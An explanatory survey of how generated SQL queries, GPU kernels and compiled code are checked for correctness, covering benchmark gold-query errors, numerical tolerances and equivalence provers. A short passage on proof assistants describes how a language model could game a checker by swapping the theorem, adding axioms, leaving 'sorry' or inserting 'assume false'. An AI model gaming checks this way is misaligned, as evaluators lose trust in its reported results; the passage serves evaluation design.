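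*Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) found that between 0.61% and 24.43% of the counterexamples from the verification tools it tested were spurious. For one of these, both queries returned −1 in SQLite, but their results differed in MySQL. An evaluator should therefore check counterexamples on the engine that will run the queries. Asking a language model to imagine a counterexample without running anything is much less reliable. In *The Stochastic Shift*, this method rejected about 32% of correct queries.

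### Ten systems on BIRD

Klopfenstein and colleagues obtained the queries that ten text-to-SQL systems wrote for 1,533 BIRD questions. They ran SpotIt only on queries that passed the official test, and limited its search to five rows per table and 600 seconds. When SpotIt found a counterexample, it did so in less than four seconds on average for every system.

They also tried cross-checking, which runs every system's query on the counterexamples SpotIt found for other systems' answers to the same question. This only requires running the queries, so it can catch mistakes in queries that the solver can't handle. The table shows the six systems with the highest execution accuracy, with ranks in brackets.

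| System | Execution accuracy | SpotIt | SpotIt with cross-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL (32B) | 71.32% (1) | 58.80% (3) | 57.82% (4) |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.53% (2) | 59.84% (1) | 59.13% (1) |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.36% (3) | 55.87% (6) | 55.02% (6) |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.23% (4) | 59.45% (2) | 59.00% (2) |
| CSC-SQL (7B) | 69.17% (5) | 58.54% (4) | 57.95% (3) |
| RSL-SQL | 67.67% (6) | 56.58% (5) | 55.80% (5) |

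The ten systems' scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points, or by 10.2 to 14.3 with cross-checking. The bottom four kept their ranks. Some of the rank changes near the top reflect tiny differences, such as GenaSQL-2's two-question lead over GenaSQL-1 after cross-checking. Alpha-SQL fell further, from two questions ahead of GenaSQL-1 on the official test to 55 behind under SpotIt.

If SpotIt can't translate a query or runs out of time, it returns no counterexample, and the query counts as correct. On BIRD, it could translate 93.6% to 97.1% of the pairs that had passed the official test, so few went unchecked.

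SpotIt worked less well on Spider 2.0, a harder benchmark. GPT-5 passed the official test on 57 of its 135 SQLite questions, and OmniSQL passed on 46. SpotIt could translate only about half of GPT-5's passing pairs and 61% of OmniSQL's, mainly because it doesn't support window functions, which calculate things like rankings and running totals. It found differences for 8 of GPT-5's queries and 16 of OmniSQL's, which is more than half of the OmniSQL queries it could check. OmniSQL's reported accuracy fell from 34.1% to 22.2%, but this still counts the unchecked queries as correct, so the true fall may be much larger.

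The bound on rows can also make a search miss differences. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied it from one to seven rows for CSC-SQL (32B), they found many more counterexamples with two rows than with one, but few more beyond three. This supports the assumption that most differences show up on small databases. However, *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) criticises evaluators' trust in such searches. In one set of queries used to evaluate VeriEQL, a fifth of the pairs for which it had found no difference were not equivalent, and two of these needed counterexamples with over a thousand rows.

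### When the gold query is wrong

SpotIt's lower scores may not be closer to the truth, because some of the gold queries are wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined counterexamples for 50 randomly chosen queries from CSC-SQL (32B). The generated query was wrong in 26% of cases, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the gold query was wrong in 64%.

If that sample is representative, only about 50 of the 192 queries that SpotIt newly rejected for this system were wrong. Rejecting just those would lower the system's score by about 3 points, whereas SpotIt lowered it by 12.5.

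On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test and then failed SpotIt with cross-checking. Klopfenstein and colleagues found faulty gold queries for 31 of these questions and ambiguity in 3. The systems were wrong on only 2. One of the 36 questions asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein, where "-" and "+-" mark normal results. The gold query contains this condition:

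```sql
WHERE T2.rnp != '-' OR '+-'
```

The author presumably wanted to exclude both "-" and "+-". But SQLite treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only "-". On the stored database, the gold query still returns the same date of birth as a correct query. SpotIt exposed the mistake with a database containing one patient, whose result was "+-".

Other errors are easier to see. One question asks which country's petrol station had the first paying customer on a certain day, but the gold query sorts the times in descending order and finds the last customer. In another case, the annotator's hint gives the normal range for uric acid as above 6.5 instead of at most 6.5, and the gold query follows it.

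### Questions with several right answers

It can be hard to tell which of two queries is wrong. For a question about male patients with Behçet's disease, the gold query counts a patient once for each matching examination, while the generated query counts each patient once. Both return 2 on the stored database. The wording "how many patients" seems to favour counting each patient once, but Klopfenstein and colleagues accept either reading because a hospital might want to measure its workload or the number of people it treated.

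Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, argue that a single gold query can't represent such questions. If somebody asks for the first name of the oldest person and two people tie for oldest, a query could reasonably return both names or just one. The database can also be unclear. In their example, a column called `active` contains T for true, F for false and S for suspended, and it isn't obvious whether "inactive people" includes the suspended ones.

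BIRD ignores duplicates, partly to allow for ambiguity. Renggli and colleagues point out that this relaxation applies to every question, including ones where duplicates matter. *ROSE* (2026) instead judges both queries against the question, so it can mark the gold query as wrong or accept both as valid readings.

### Annotation errors and rankings

SpotIt finds faulty gold queries only where a generated query passes the official test and then differs from the gold query on another database. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a more direct search for errors. An AI agent ran queries against each database to test the gold query's assumptions. SQL experts then checked every problem the agent reported and looked for similar ones in other examples.

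The audit found errors in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, including 161 that an earlier review had reported. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0 for the Snowflake database system, 76 of the 121 examples with public gold queries had errors (62.8%). These figures include ambiguous questions and wrong hints, so the share of faulty gold queries is lower. The audit used Spider's annotations from August 2025, and Spider's maintainers have since updated the gold queries.

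The most common error was misunderstanding the data. In a database of Californian schools, for instance, some rows describe whole districts, and several gold queries about schools failed to exclude them. Other errors were simple slips, such as swapping latitude and longitude.

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and Zhu took 100 random examples from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the gold query in 41 examples and the question in 19. In six, they also added data to the database because wrong queries had been passing by chance. They then ran 16 systems on the original and corrected versions.

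Scores rose for 12 systems and fell for 4. CHESS went from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while the original leader, Contextual-SQL, fell to seventh. Systems moved five places on average and nine at most. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was only 0.32. With 100 questions and 16 systems, some of this movement could be chance, but CHESS's 19-point gain is hard to explain by chance.

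The SpotIt study also evaluated CHESS, whose score fell from 63.6% to 52.9%. The two studies used different sets of questions, but the contrast shows that a stricter comparison can make an evaluation worse, because SpotIt is more likely than the official test to reject a correct answer when the gold query is wrong. But part of CHESS's gain in the other study came from clearer questions. Of the 26 answers that changed from wrong to right, 12 followed a correction to the gold query alone, and 14 followed changes to both the query and the question or hint.

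### U-expressions

For evaluators who trust their gold queries, newer methods can find more differences, and some can prove that there are none. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bound to be Complete*, use U-expressions, which describe a query by how many times each possible row t appears in its result. In their example, the first query lists hotels with fewer than four stars and then, separately, hotels that cost less than 500. The second lists only those with fewer than four stars. If hotel(t) is the number of times t appears in the table and a condition in square brackets is 1 when true and 0 when false, the queries become

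f₁(t) = hotel(t) · [star < 4] + hotel(t) · [price < 500]

f₂(t) = hotel(t) · [star < 4]

The queries differ if some table and row make f₁(t) and f₂(t) unequal. Any hotel that costs less than 500 makes them unequal, because f₁ includes it one more time than f₂.

Ordinary algebra can also prove that two queries are equivalent. Suppose one query selects the rows of tables R and S that meet a condition p and then combines them, keeping duplicates. Another combines the tables first and then selects. Their U-expressions are equal for tables of any size:

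R(t) · [p(t)] + S(t) · [p(t)] = (R(t) + S(t)) · [p(t)]

SQLSolver, an earlier tool, automates proofs of this kind. It approximates some expressions, which can cause it to miss a proof but not to accept a false one, and it can't produce counterexamples. Ding and colleagues' new tool, SQLution, instead searches for counterexamples up to a bound.

SQLution's bound limits the number of distinct rows in each table, but each row may appear any number of times. Even with a bound of one, it can distinguish `SELECT a` from `SELECT DISTINCT a` by using a table that contains the same row twice. Ding and colleagues tested it on 271 non-equivalent pairs of generated and gold queries from the original Spider benchmark. It found counterexamples for 269 pairs with a bound of four, and for the other two with a bound of ten. A tool called Polygon found counterexamples for 140 pairs and VeriEQL for 81. SQLution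 found more mostly because it supports more of SQL.

### From bounded checks to proofs

For some queries, *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* calculates a bound that is guaranteed to be high enough. Its simplest example compares two queries for the names of VIP customers. One returns each name once, and the other returns it once per customer with that name. If N customers share a name, the results contain 1 and N copies of it. The difference, N − 1, is zero for one customer but not for two, so a counterexample needs two rows.

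More complicated queries may have several columns whose values affect the number of copies. If those columns take N₁, N₂, … different values, the number of copies is a polynomial in these numbers. When two queries are not equivalent, the difference between their polynomials can't be zero for every combination of ones and twos. Two values per column are therefore enough to reveal a difference, which gives a limit on the size of the smallest counterexample:

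number of rows ≤ 2^w · |Q|

Here |Q| is the number of times the larger query refers to a table, and w is the largest number of such columns in any one reference. For the VIP customers, w and |Q| are both 1, so the limit is two rows. If a solver shows that two queries agree on every database up to the limit, the queries are equivalent on all databases.

The result applies to queries that join tables and select rows by equality, and to some that compare values with constants. It assumes stored tables contain no duplicate rows, and it doesn't cover sums or averages, which are common in text-to-SQL questions. The limit also grows quickly with the number of such columns. If each query uses a table once, two columns give a limit of four rows, which is within SpotIt's bound of five, but three give eight, which exceeds it.

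Gadgil and colleagues' SeQLean instead proves equivalence for databases of any size in Lean, a programming language with computer-checked proofs. One example query keeps only groups in which the average of x² is at least the square of the average of x. Every group satisfies this, because a variance is never negative, so removing the condition doesn't change the result. SeQLean proves this from theorems in Lean's mathematical library, while VeriEQL could confirm it only for tables with up to three rows.

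SeQLean's automatic method proved 110 of 393 pairs of equivalent queries from the database project Apache Calcite. Proofs written by a language model and checked by Lean added two more. SeQLean treats tables and results as sets, so it can't distinguish `SELECT name` from `SELECT DISTINCT name`. It found 15 supposed counterexamples among the Calcite pairs, but Gadgil and colleagues discarded them all because they came from flaws in their model of SQL. The proofs rely on the same model, so two queries that SeQLean proves equivalent could still give different results in a real database.

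## GPU kernels: numerical tests against equivalence checkers

Proofs about GPU kernels have a weakness like SeQLean's, because they usually treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads on a graphics processor run at once, each on its own part of the data. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) reports that a few dozen operations, such as matrix multiplication and normalisation, account for nearly all of a language model's computation. Engineers keep rewriting the kernels for these operations to suit new hardware and number formats. A working version already exists, so a new kernel is useful only if it is faster or cheaper to run.

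Language models now do some of this rewriting. *KernelBench* (2025) tests whether a model can write a faster version of a reference program in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Its fast_p score counts kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. In early 2025, models beat PyTorch's standard mode on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) report that GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91.1% of 56 single-operation tasks and achieved verified speedups on 22.

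### Why tests need a tolerance

Floating-point numbers have limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the result. In 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A fast kernel divides a long sum among many threads, which changes the order, so two correct kernels rarely agree to the last digit.

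Tests therefore accept a candidate's output c if it is close enough to the reference's output r:

|c − r| ≤ atol + rtol · |r|

The absolute tolerance, atol, is the same for every output, while the relative part grows with the size of r. Here is what the rule accepts when both tolerances are 0.01:

| Reference output | Allowed difference | Accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.96 to 3.04 |
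| 0.03 | 0.0103 | 0.0197 to 0.0403 |
| 0.000003 | 0.01000003 | about −0.01 to 0.01 |

In the last row, 0 passes, and so does 0.009, which is 3,000 times too large.

A kernel that returns only zeros can pass some KernelBench tests, which use tolerances of 0.01 for 16-bit numbers and 0.0001 for 32-bit ones. One task is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the average output is about 0.0000025, far below either tolerance, and a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues found that such kernels pass on 4 of 60 tasks with 16-bit numbers and on 2 with 32-bit numbers.

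Two wrong softmax kernels in the researchers' own experiments had passed this way. One applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. For two days, the researchers considered it their best result. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and appeared to be 283 times as fast as PyTorch, which was physically impossible.

One recommended test divides the size of the total error by the size of the whole correct output and requires a result below 2%. An all-zero output scores 100%, so it fails. Other checks cover how much of the output the kernel wrote and, for softmax, whether each row adds up to 1.

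### Tolerances that reject correct kernels

A fixed tolerance can also be too strict. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) found that PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs from the Liger kernel library, often because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case, the exact answer was about 0.00146491, the kernel returned 0.00146484, and the 16-bit PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158.

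Developers often respond by loosening the tolerance. From the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One current Liger test has an absolute tolerance of 10,000.

Shi's tool, numoracle, instead calculates an allowance for each output from the input and the places where the kernel may round. For a sum of n products xᵢyᵢ, the usual worst-case bound on the error is about

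n · u · Σ|xᵢyᵢ|,

where u is the largest relative error from one rounding. If the rounding errors point in random directions, many cancel, and a bound that holds with high probability is about

λ · √n · u · Σ|xᵢyᵢ|,

where λ sets the confidence level. With 4,096 products, √n is only 64. The formula adds up absolute values because large terms can cancel and leave a small result with a large rounding error, as in the example with 100,000,000.

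On one GPU, numoracle caught 116 of 124 mutants, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances. It raised no false alarms in the main tests, which included 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs. The assumption about random directions fails on some inputs, such as arrays of identical values, so numoracle also has a stricter mode that doesn't rely on this assumption.

### Inputs that expose more errors

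*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested KernelBench's check on 7,384 mutants, which are kernels with deliberately introduced faults. Each mutant had a known input that exposed its fault. KernelBench's check, using five random inputs and with both tolerances set to 0.01, missed 16.9% of them.

| Kind of fault | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | plus becomes minus | 8.7% |
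| Indexing | swapped axes | 14.4% |
| Semantic | different handling of ties | 14.9% |
| Boundary | missing check at the end of an array | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | threads no longer wait for each other | 27.8% |
| Precision | running total kept in 16 bits | 78.6% |

More random inputs of the same kind wouldn't find many of these faults. KernelBench draws numbers between 0 and 1, so a kernel that fails to replace negative numbers with 0 still gives the right answer on all of them. Its array sizes also tend to divide evenly into blocks, so the code for leftover elements rarely runs.

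*KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 176 tasks, describes an AI agent's faulty kernel for calculating the mean of eˣ over an array. If the array has 1,000 numbers and the kernel works in blocks of 1,024, it fills the 24 spare places with zeros. Each zero adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum, so the mean is 0.024 too high. For normally distributed inputs the correct mean is about 1.65, and with absolute and relative tolerances both at 0.01 the allowed difference is 0.0265, so the kernel passes the test. With 900 numbers the error is 0.138 and the kernel fails, while with 1,024 there is no error.

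KernelBenchX runs each kernel on ordinary random inputs and again on inputs with outliers, where each number has a 0.1% chance of being multiplied by 50. The best of five generation methods passed 30.7% of the tasks. The main results don't show how many kernels failed only because of the outliers.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 24 kernels against a 64-bit reference, using varied array sizes and both 32-bit and 16-bit numbers. Fifteen kernels were correct, and Sarkar had planted mistakes typical of language models in the other 9. The tests caught all 9 without rejecting a correct kernel. They gave the same verdicts on five types of GPU for an extended set of 10 faulty and 16 correct kernels. One faulty softmax kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with mixed sizes but none of 10 with regular sizes.

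Sarkar reports that a conventional check on one array size passed all the faulty kernels, but that check may have been unusually weak. One planted mistake doubles every output of GELU, a common function, and a check with a tolerance of 0.01 should normally catch that. In *KernelMutate*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) adapted a five-input check with that tolerance to the extended set, and it caught all ten faulty kernels.

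Harsher inputs can also cause false rejections. Du and colleagues reconstructed a published method that draws numbers across six orders of magnitude, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times because large numbers of opposite sign cancelled. Choosing two suitable inputs per task worked better, catching 98.0% of the mutants and 94.8% of mutants that the researchers hadn't used to choose the inputs.

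### KernelMutate: testing accepted kernels

Li and colleagues also tested 838 kernels that three public collections of generated code had already accepted. They first used mutants to learn which inputs expose which faults. Their full suite runs each kernel up to 32 times, with inputs that include extreme values, different sign patterns and 16-bit numbers.

| Tests | Kernels that failed, out of 838 |
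|---|---|
| 5 random inputs | 177 |
| 32 random inputs | 179 |
| 32 boundary inputs, such as zeros and extreme values | 309 |
| Full suite | 692 |

Far fewer than 692 kernels were wrong. Of the 548 kernels that passed on five random inputs, 136 (24.8%) failed a later test with 32-bit numbers. Another 362 failed only with 16-bit numbers. Of those, 359 couldn't run on 16-bit numbers at all, and their publishers had generally not promised that they would.

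Some of the 136 failures are also debatable. One kernel gives the right output but overwrites negative numbers in its input, which the reference leaves unchanged. That matters only if the surrounding program uses the input again. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports a higher rate in another public collection, where 39.5% of accepted kernels had faults that would count as errors under any tolerance.

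Testing with five random inputs missed 77 (12.5%) of the 616 mutants that Li and colleagues had shown to differ from the original. They couldn't classify another 450 mutants, so the true miss rate is uncertain.

A kernel can also pass its tests without running. One candidate contained custom GPU code, but its main function called only PyTorch's own operations, so every test compared PyTorch with PyTorch. When the researchers ran the custom code, it returned an array with three dimensions instead of four.

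The full suite took about 4.7 minutes of GPU-machine time per kernel, compared with 1.5 minutes for five random inputs. Selecting each kernel's tests with the mutants found the same 692 failures in 26% less machine time. However, the boundary tests and a separate set of 16-bit tests together also found all 692, so the study doesn't show that the mutants were necessary.

### Volta: proving two kernels equivalent

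Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, take a different approach with Volta, which uses symbolic execution to compare two kernels on all inputs of a fixed size. For a softmax of two numbers a and b, a simple reference computes the first output as

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

Fast versions usually subtract the larger number, m, first:

eᵃ⁻ᵐ / (eᵃ⁻ᵐ + eᵇ⁻ᵐ).

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by eᵐ gives the first. Volta reaches this kind of conclusion from the compiled code:

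1. It fixes the array sizes and the number of threads, so that it can follow every loop and branch.
2. It runs each thread on unknown inputs until the thread reaches a barrier, where threads wait for one another. It records every memory location that the thread reads or writes.
3. It reports a data race if two threads use the same location without synchronising in between and at least one of them writes to it. In a race, the result can depend on which thread gets there first.
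4. If there is no race, it rewrites the two formulas for each output in a standard form and compares them.

Volta tries only one order of running the threads. This is enough because Driscoll and colleagues proved that if one order finishes without a race or a deadlock, every other order gives the same result. The proof assistant Agda checked the central step.

Volta treats all numbers as exact real numbers. A proof that floating-point results match the reference program's would fail for many correct kernels because they add numbers in a different order.

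The method is complete for a limited class of kernels. Their branches and memory addresses can't depend on the numbers in the arrays, which rules out sorting. Comparing their outputs must also come down to asking whether a sum of this form is always zero:

p₁(x)·e^h₁(x) + p₂(x)·e^h₂(x) + …

In the sum of terms p·e^h, each p and h is a polynomial, and no two of the h's differ only by a constant. Along almost any direction, one exponential eventually outgrows the others, so the sum is zero everywhere only if every p is zero. Volta can check this by collecting terms. The completeness proof doesn't cover the maximum in the fast softmax, although Volta handles common uses of the maximum. Volta doesn't support square roots, which many normalisation kernels need.

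Volta finished every check in under three minutes:

| Kernels | Written by | Time per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of 128 numbers, race-free versions | People | under 0.01 s |
| Matrix multiplication, 7 versions | People | 121–135 s |
| FlashAttention, 3 versions | People | 158–163 s |
| Image convolution | Language model | 46 s |
| Matrix multiplication, 3 versions | Claude Code | 42–53 s |

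It also found races in three kernels from a well-known NVIDIA tutorial. Each comparison covers only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way, so it could miss a mistake that affects only the last, partly filled block.

### Racer: looking for bugs in published libraries

Vu and Tan built Racer to check all the blocks, including when the two kernels divide the work differently. Racer subtracts one output formula from the other and uses an algebra program to try to simplify the difference to zero. If that fails, it tries exact fractions as inputs and then uses the SMT solver Z3. It returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" with a counterexample, or "unknown".

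Vu and Tan ran Racer on 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects. For 1,698 (70.5%), it proved equivalence in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug. Each proof covers only the array sizes in its configuration. Racer rejected 499 kernels (20.7%) because they used features it doesn't support. Another 197 needed a closer look, and 14 timed out.

The researchers found 82 distinct bugs in 23 libraries. Of these, 76 were new, and developers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 so far. The kernels came from published libraries, so the results don't give an error rate for code written by language models.

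A test's tolerance can hide a wrong formula, as with one bug in a normalisation kernel. The kernel stores s = 1/√(v + ε), where v is the variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It should recover the variance as 1/s² − ε, but it adds ε instead. The result is too large by 2ε, and tests miss the error if 2ε is below their tolerance. Racer compares the formulas exactly, so it finds the error however small ε is.

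Vu and Tan also considered which of the 82 bugs other methods would find. They ran Volta and NVIDIA's memory checker, and judged what an ideal tester would catch if it could try every possible array of inputs in the right configuration.

| Why tests miss the bug | Bugs | Ideal tester | Memory checker | Volta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rare input values trigger it | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| It depends on old memory contents or untested settings | 11 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
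| The kernel writes outside its output array | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| The error is below the tolerance | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 52 | 40 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 82 | 47 | 18 | 9 |

Volta's total is low mostly because unsupported instructions stopped it in 41 cases. The comparison favours Racer because it includes only bugs found with Racer. A test that varied the right setting would easily catch some of the bugs in the second row.

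### Overflow and rounding

The two softmax formulas are equivalent for real numbers but not on a GPU. If a is 100, eᵃ is about 2.7 × 10⁴³, which is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. The simple version then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN (not a number), while the version that subtracts the maximum works. If the reference subtracts the maximum and the candidate doesn't, a proof over real numbers would still show that the two are equivalent. A test with an input of 100 would catch the mistake. KernelBench's inputs never would, because they lie between 0 and 1, but KernelBenchX's outliers could, because they can turn a 2 into 100.

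Rounding causes a similar problem. If a kernel adds up 4,096 ones in FP16, the usual 16-bit floating-point format, the running total stops at 2,048 because 2,049 isn't representable and rounds back down. Volta and Racer would both calculate 4,096.

| Error in the candidate | Numerical tests | Proof over real numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow | Catch it if an input is large enough | Misses it |
| Too much rounding | Catch it if the error exceeds the tolerance | Misses it |
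| Wrong formula with a tiny effect | Usually miss it | Catches it |
| Wrong result at one exact value | Usually miss it | Catches it |
| Data race | May miss it, depending on timing | Catches it if the checker supports the kernel |

Some data races never affect the output. *LARK* (2026), a system in which language models write proofs for the proof checker Lean, found one in a softmax kernel from the llm.c project. The kernel discards the value involved, so comparing outputs can't reveal the race.

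Exact formulas can also cause false rejections. If a kernel deliberately replaces a slow function with a close approximation, a numerical test would accept it, but a checker would reject it as a different function. Racer avoids this for some standard routines. For example, it recognises the compiled code for a logarithm and treats it as an exact logarithm.

KernelBench's tests missed most precision faults, and a proof over real numbers would accept many of the same faults. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) describes proofs about floating-point values, but these have to allow for harmless changes in the order of addition. For now, an evaluator can use Racer or Volta to check the formula and then test the kernel on large and awkward inputs, with a tolerance calculated for each output as in numoracle.

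## Proving equivalence for compiled and translated code

A compiler rewrites a program in steps, and a mistake in any step can change what the program does. Proving that a whole compiler never makes such a mistake takes experts years. Translation validation, an approach from the late 1990s, instead uses a separate tool that tries to prove, for each translation, that the output does what the input did. The approach also suits code translated by language models because, as Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026) point out in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, a model doesn't follow a procedure that anyone could verify in advance.

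### Refinement and undefined behaviour

Here is a small C function that asks whether a number gets bigger when you add 1:

```c
bool grows(int x) {
    return x + 1 > x;
}
```

If a C function takes an `int` `x` and returns `x + 1 > x`, a compiler may replace its body with `return true`. The largest 32-bit `int` is 2,147,483,647, and on most processors adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648. The original would then return false for that number, while the optimised version returns true. The optimisation is still correct because overflow of an `int` is undefined behaviour, which means the C standard places no requirement on what the program does. A tool that required equal results on every input would reject this valid optimisation.

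Compiler developers therefore check refinement, which requires the original program to allow every behaviour of the new one. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change the meaning of code, but in permitted ways. Refinement works in only one direction. Replacing `return true` with `x + 1 > x` would be wrong, because it would add undefined behaviour.

Clang, a widely used C compiler, and the standard Rust compiler are both built on the LLVM framework. They translate programs into an intermediate language, LLVM IR, and optimise them there. LLVM's manual on undefined behaviour gives division by zero as an example. The developers could have defined the result as zero, but they left it undefined because they had no interest in the result.

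Division by zero is "immediate" undefined behaviour, after which the program may do anything. Some other operations, such as an addition that overflows although the compiler has marked it as non-overflowing, produce a special value called poison. Poison spreads through later calculations and causes immediate undefined behaviour only where the program needs an actual value, for instance to choose a branch. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement by what the original does on each input:

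| Original | New version |
|---|---|
| Triggers immediate undefined behaviour | May do anything |
| Returns poison | May return poison or any value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour |
| Returns an ordinary value | Must return the same value, without immediate undefined behaviour |

If the original has no undefined behaviour on any input, refinement is the same as equivalence.

### Alive2: one question for a solver

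Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, presented a tool that checks refinement between two versions of an LLVM IR function. Alive2 turns both versions into formulas and gives an SMT solver a single question. Leaving poison aside, the question is:

*Is there an input on which the original is well defined, and the new version either has undefined behaviour or returns a different result?*

For `grows`, the solver looks for a 32-bit x other than 2,147,483,647 for which x + 1 > x is false. There is none, so the optimisation is correct. It would be wrong if x were an `unsigned int`. C defines unsigned overflow as wrapping round to 0, so the original would return false for 4,294,967,295, the largest unsigned value, and the solver would find that number.

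Alive2 can be used without writing a proof or changing the compiler. Running it on LLVM's unit tests exposed 47 new bugs. The 2026 paper *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* uses it to check the general rules that language models derive from single optimisations.

Alive2 has three main limits, according to Liao and colleagues:

- **Time-outs.** The solver expands arithmetic into circuits of individual bits, which makes multiplication and division expensive. Take the claim that (x / y) · y ≤ x for unsigned numbers, where the division rounds down. It is plainly true, but Alive2 hadn't confirmed it for 32-bit numbers after two hours.
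- **Fixed widths.** A proof for 32-bit numbers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. An optimisation that involves several widths needs a separate check for each combination.
- **Bounded loops.** Alive2 checks a loop only up to a set number of turns.

Memory adds to the solver's work. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that a read or write through an unknown address could access any object in memory, so the solver has to consider all of them.

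### Proof assistants

A person can prove the claim about division in one line. Dividing x by y gives a quotient q and a remainder r, with x = qy + r. Since r is never negative, qy can't exceed x, whatever the width. A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), is a program that checks arguments like this once someone has written them out in it. Its kernel, a small piece of code, does the checking and accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

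Writing such proofs used to take experts a lot of work. Tan (2026) reports in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that published projects often contain three to ten lines of proof per line of code. Language models can now write many of these proofs, and the evaluator has to trust the proof checker's kernel but not the model. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that the models' hallucinations don't matter here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

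The kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem it was given. A model could cheat by swapping the theorem for an easier one, adding an axiom (a statement accepted without proof), or leaving a placeholder such as Lean's `sorry` in place of a step. Evaluators need separate checks for all three. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has similar loopholes. If a program contains `assume false`, the verifier accepts everything after it, because anything follows from a contradiction. *AxDafny* (2026), a system that writes Dafny programs, counts a solution only if it avoids such shortcuts and leaves the given specification unchanged.

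### Trivet

Liao and colleagues' tool, Trivet, uses Lean to prove or disprove that one piece of LLVM IR refines another. A program that uses no language model first writes the theorem and splits it into cases. It then settles the cases where the original has undefined behaviour, because those follow a standard pattern. GPT-5.5 tries to prove the remaining cases, where both versions must return the same value. Meanwhile, the model also looks for a counterexample, and Trivet turns any the model finds into a Lean proof that refinement fails.

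One of the paper's examples replaces a loop with a division. The original divides n by a, then repeatedly subtracts b from the result and counts the subtractions. The new version divides n by a · b. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the original computes 100 / 3, rounded down to 33, then subtracts 4 eight times. The new version computes 100 / 12, which also rounds down to 8.

To prove this for any number of turns, the model has to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every turn. If q is the number of subtractions so far and x is what remains, this one works:

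q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a · b)⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. At the start, q is 0 and x is ⌊n / a⌋, so the two sides are equal. Each pass through the loop raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by 1, which leaves the sum unchanged. When x is smaller than b, the second term is 0, so q is the right answer.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 74 valid and 74 invalid transformations. It proved all the valid ones, refuted 73 of the invalid ones and left one undecided.

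| Transformations | Number | Settled by Trivet | Settled by Alive2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, no loop, fixed width | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Valid, no loop, any width | 30 | 30 | not supported |
| Invalid, no loop, fixed width | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Invalid, no loop, any width | 30 | 30 | not supported |
| Valid, with a loop | 14 | 14 | not run |
| Invalid, with a loop | 14 | 13 | not run |

The 30 valid fixed-width cases probably make Alive2 look worse than a random sample would, because the researchers chose half of them to be hard for it. Alive2 proved 5 of these 15 hard cases within two hours, while Trivet proved all 15, each in under 21 minutes. On the other 15, Alive2 took less than a second each, while Trivet's median was nearly eight minutes. A compiler developer could sensibly run Alive2 first and use Trivet on the cases Alive2 doesn't prove.

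Without the ready-made case structure, the same model proved only 47 of the 60 valid loop-free transformations. On those 47, the average cost was $13.23 without the structure and $1.47 with it.

The one unresolved transformation involves undefined behaviour that is easy to overlook. A loop adds x to a total n times, and the new version computes x · n. The two agree for all ordinary numbers, but if n is 0 and x is poison, the loop never uses x and returns 0, while the multiplication returns poison. Trivet stopped without an answer after five proposed counterexamples.

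Trivet handles only integer operations so far, and only simple loops that the new version of the code removes. It doesn't support memory operations or floating-point numbers, so it couldn't check most whole programs.

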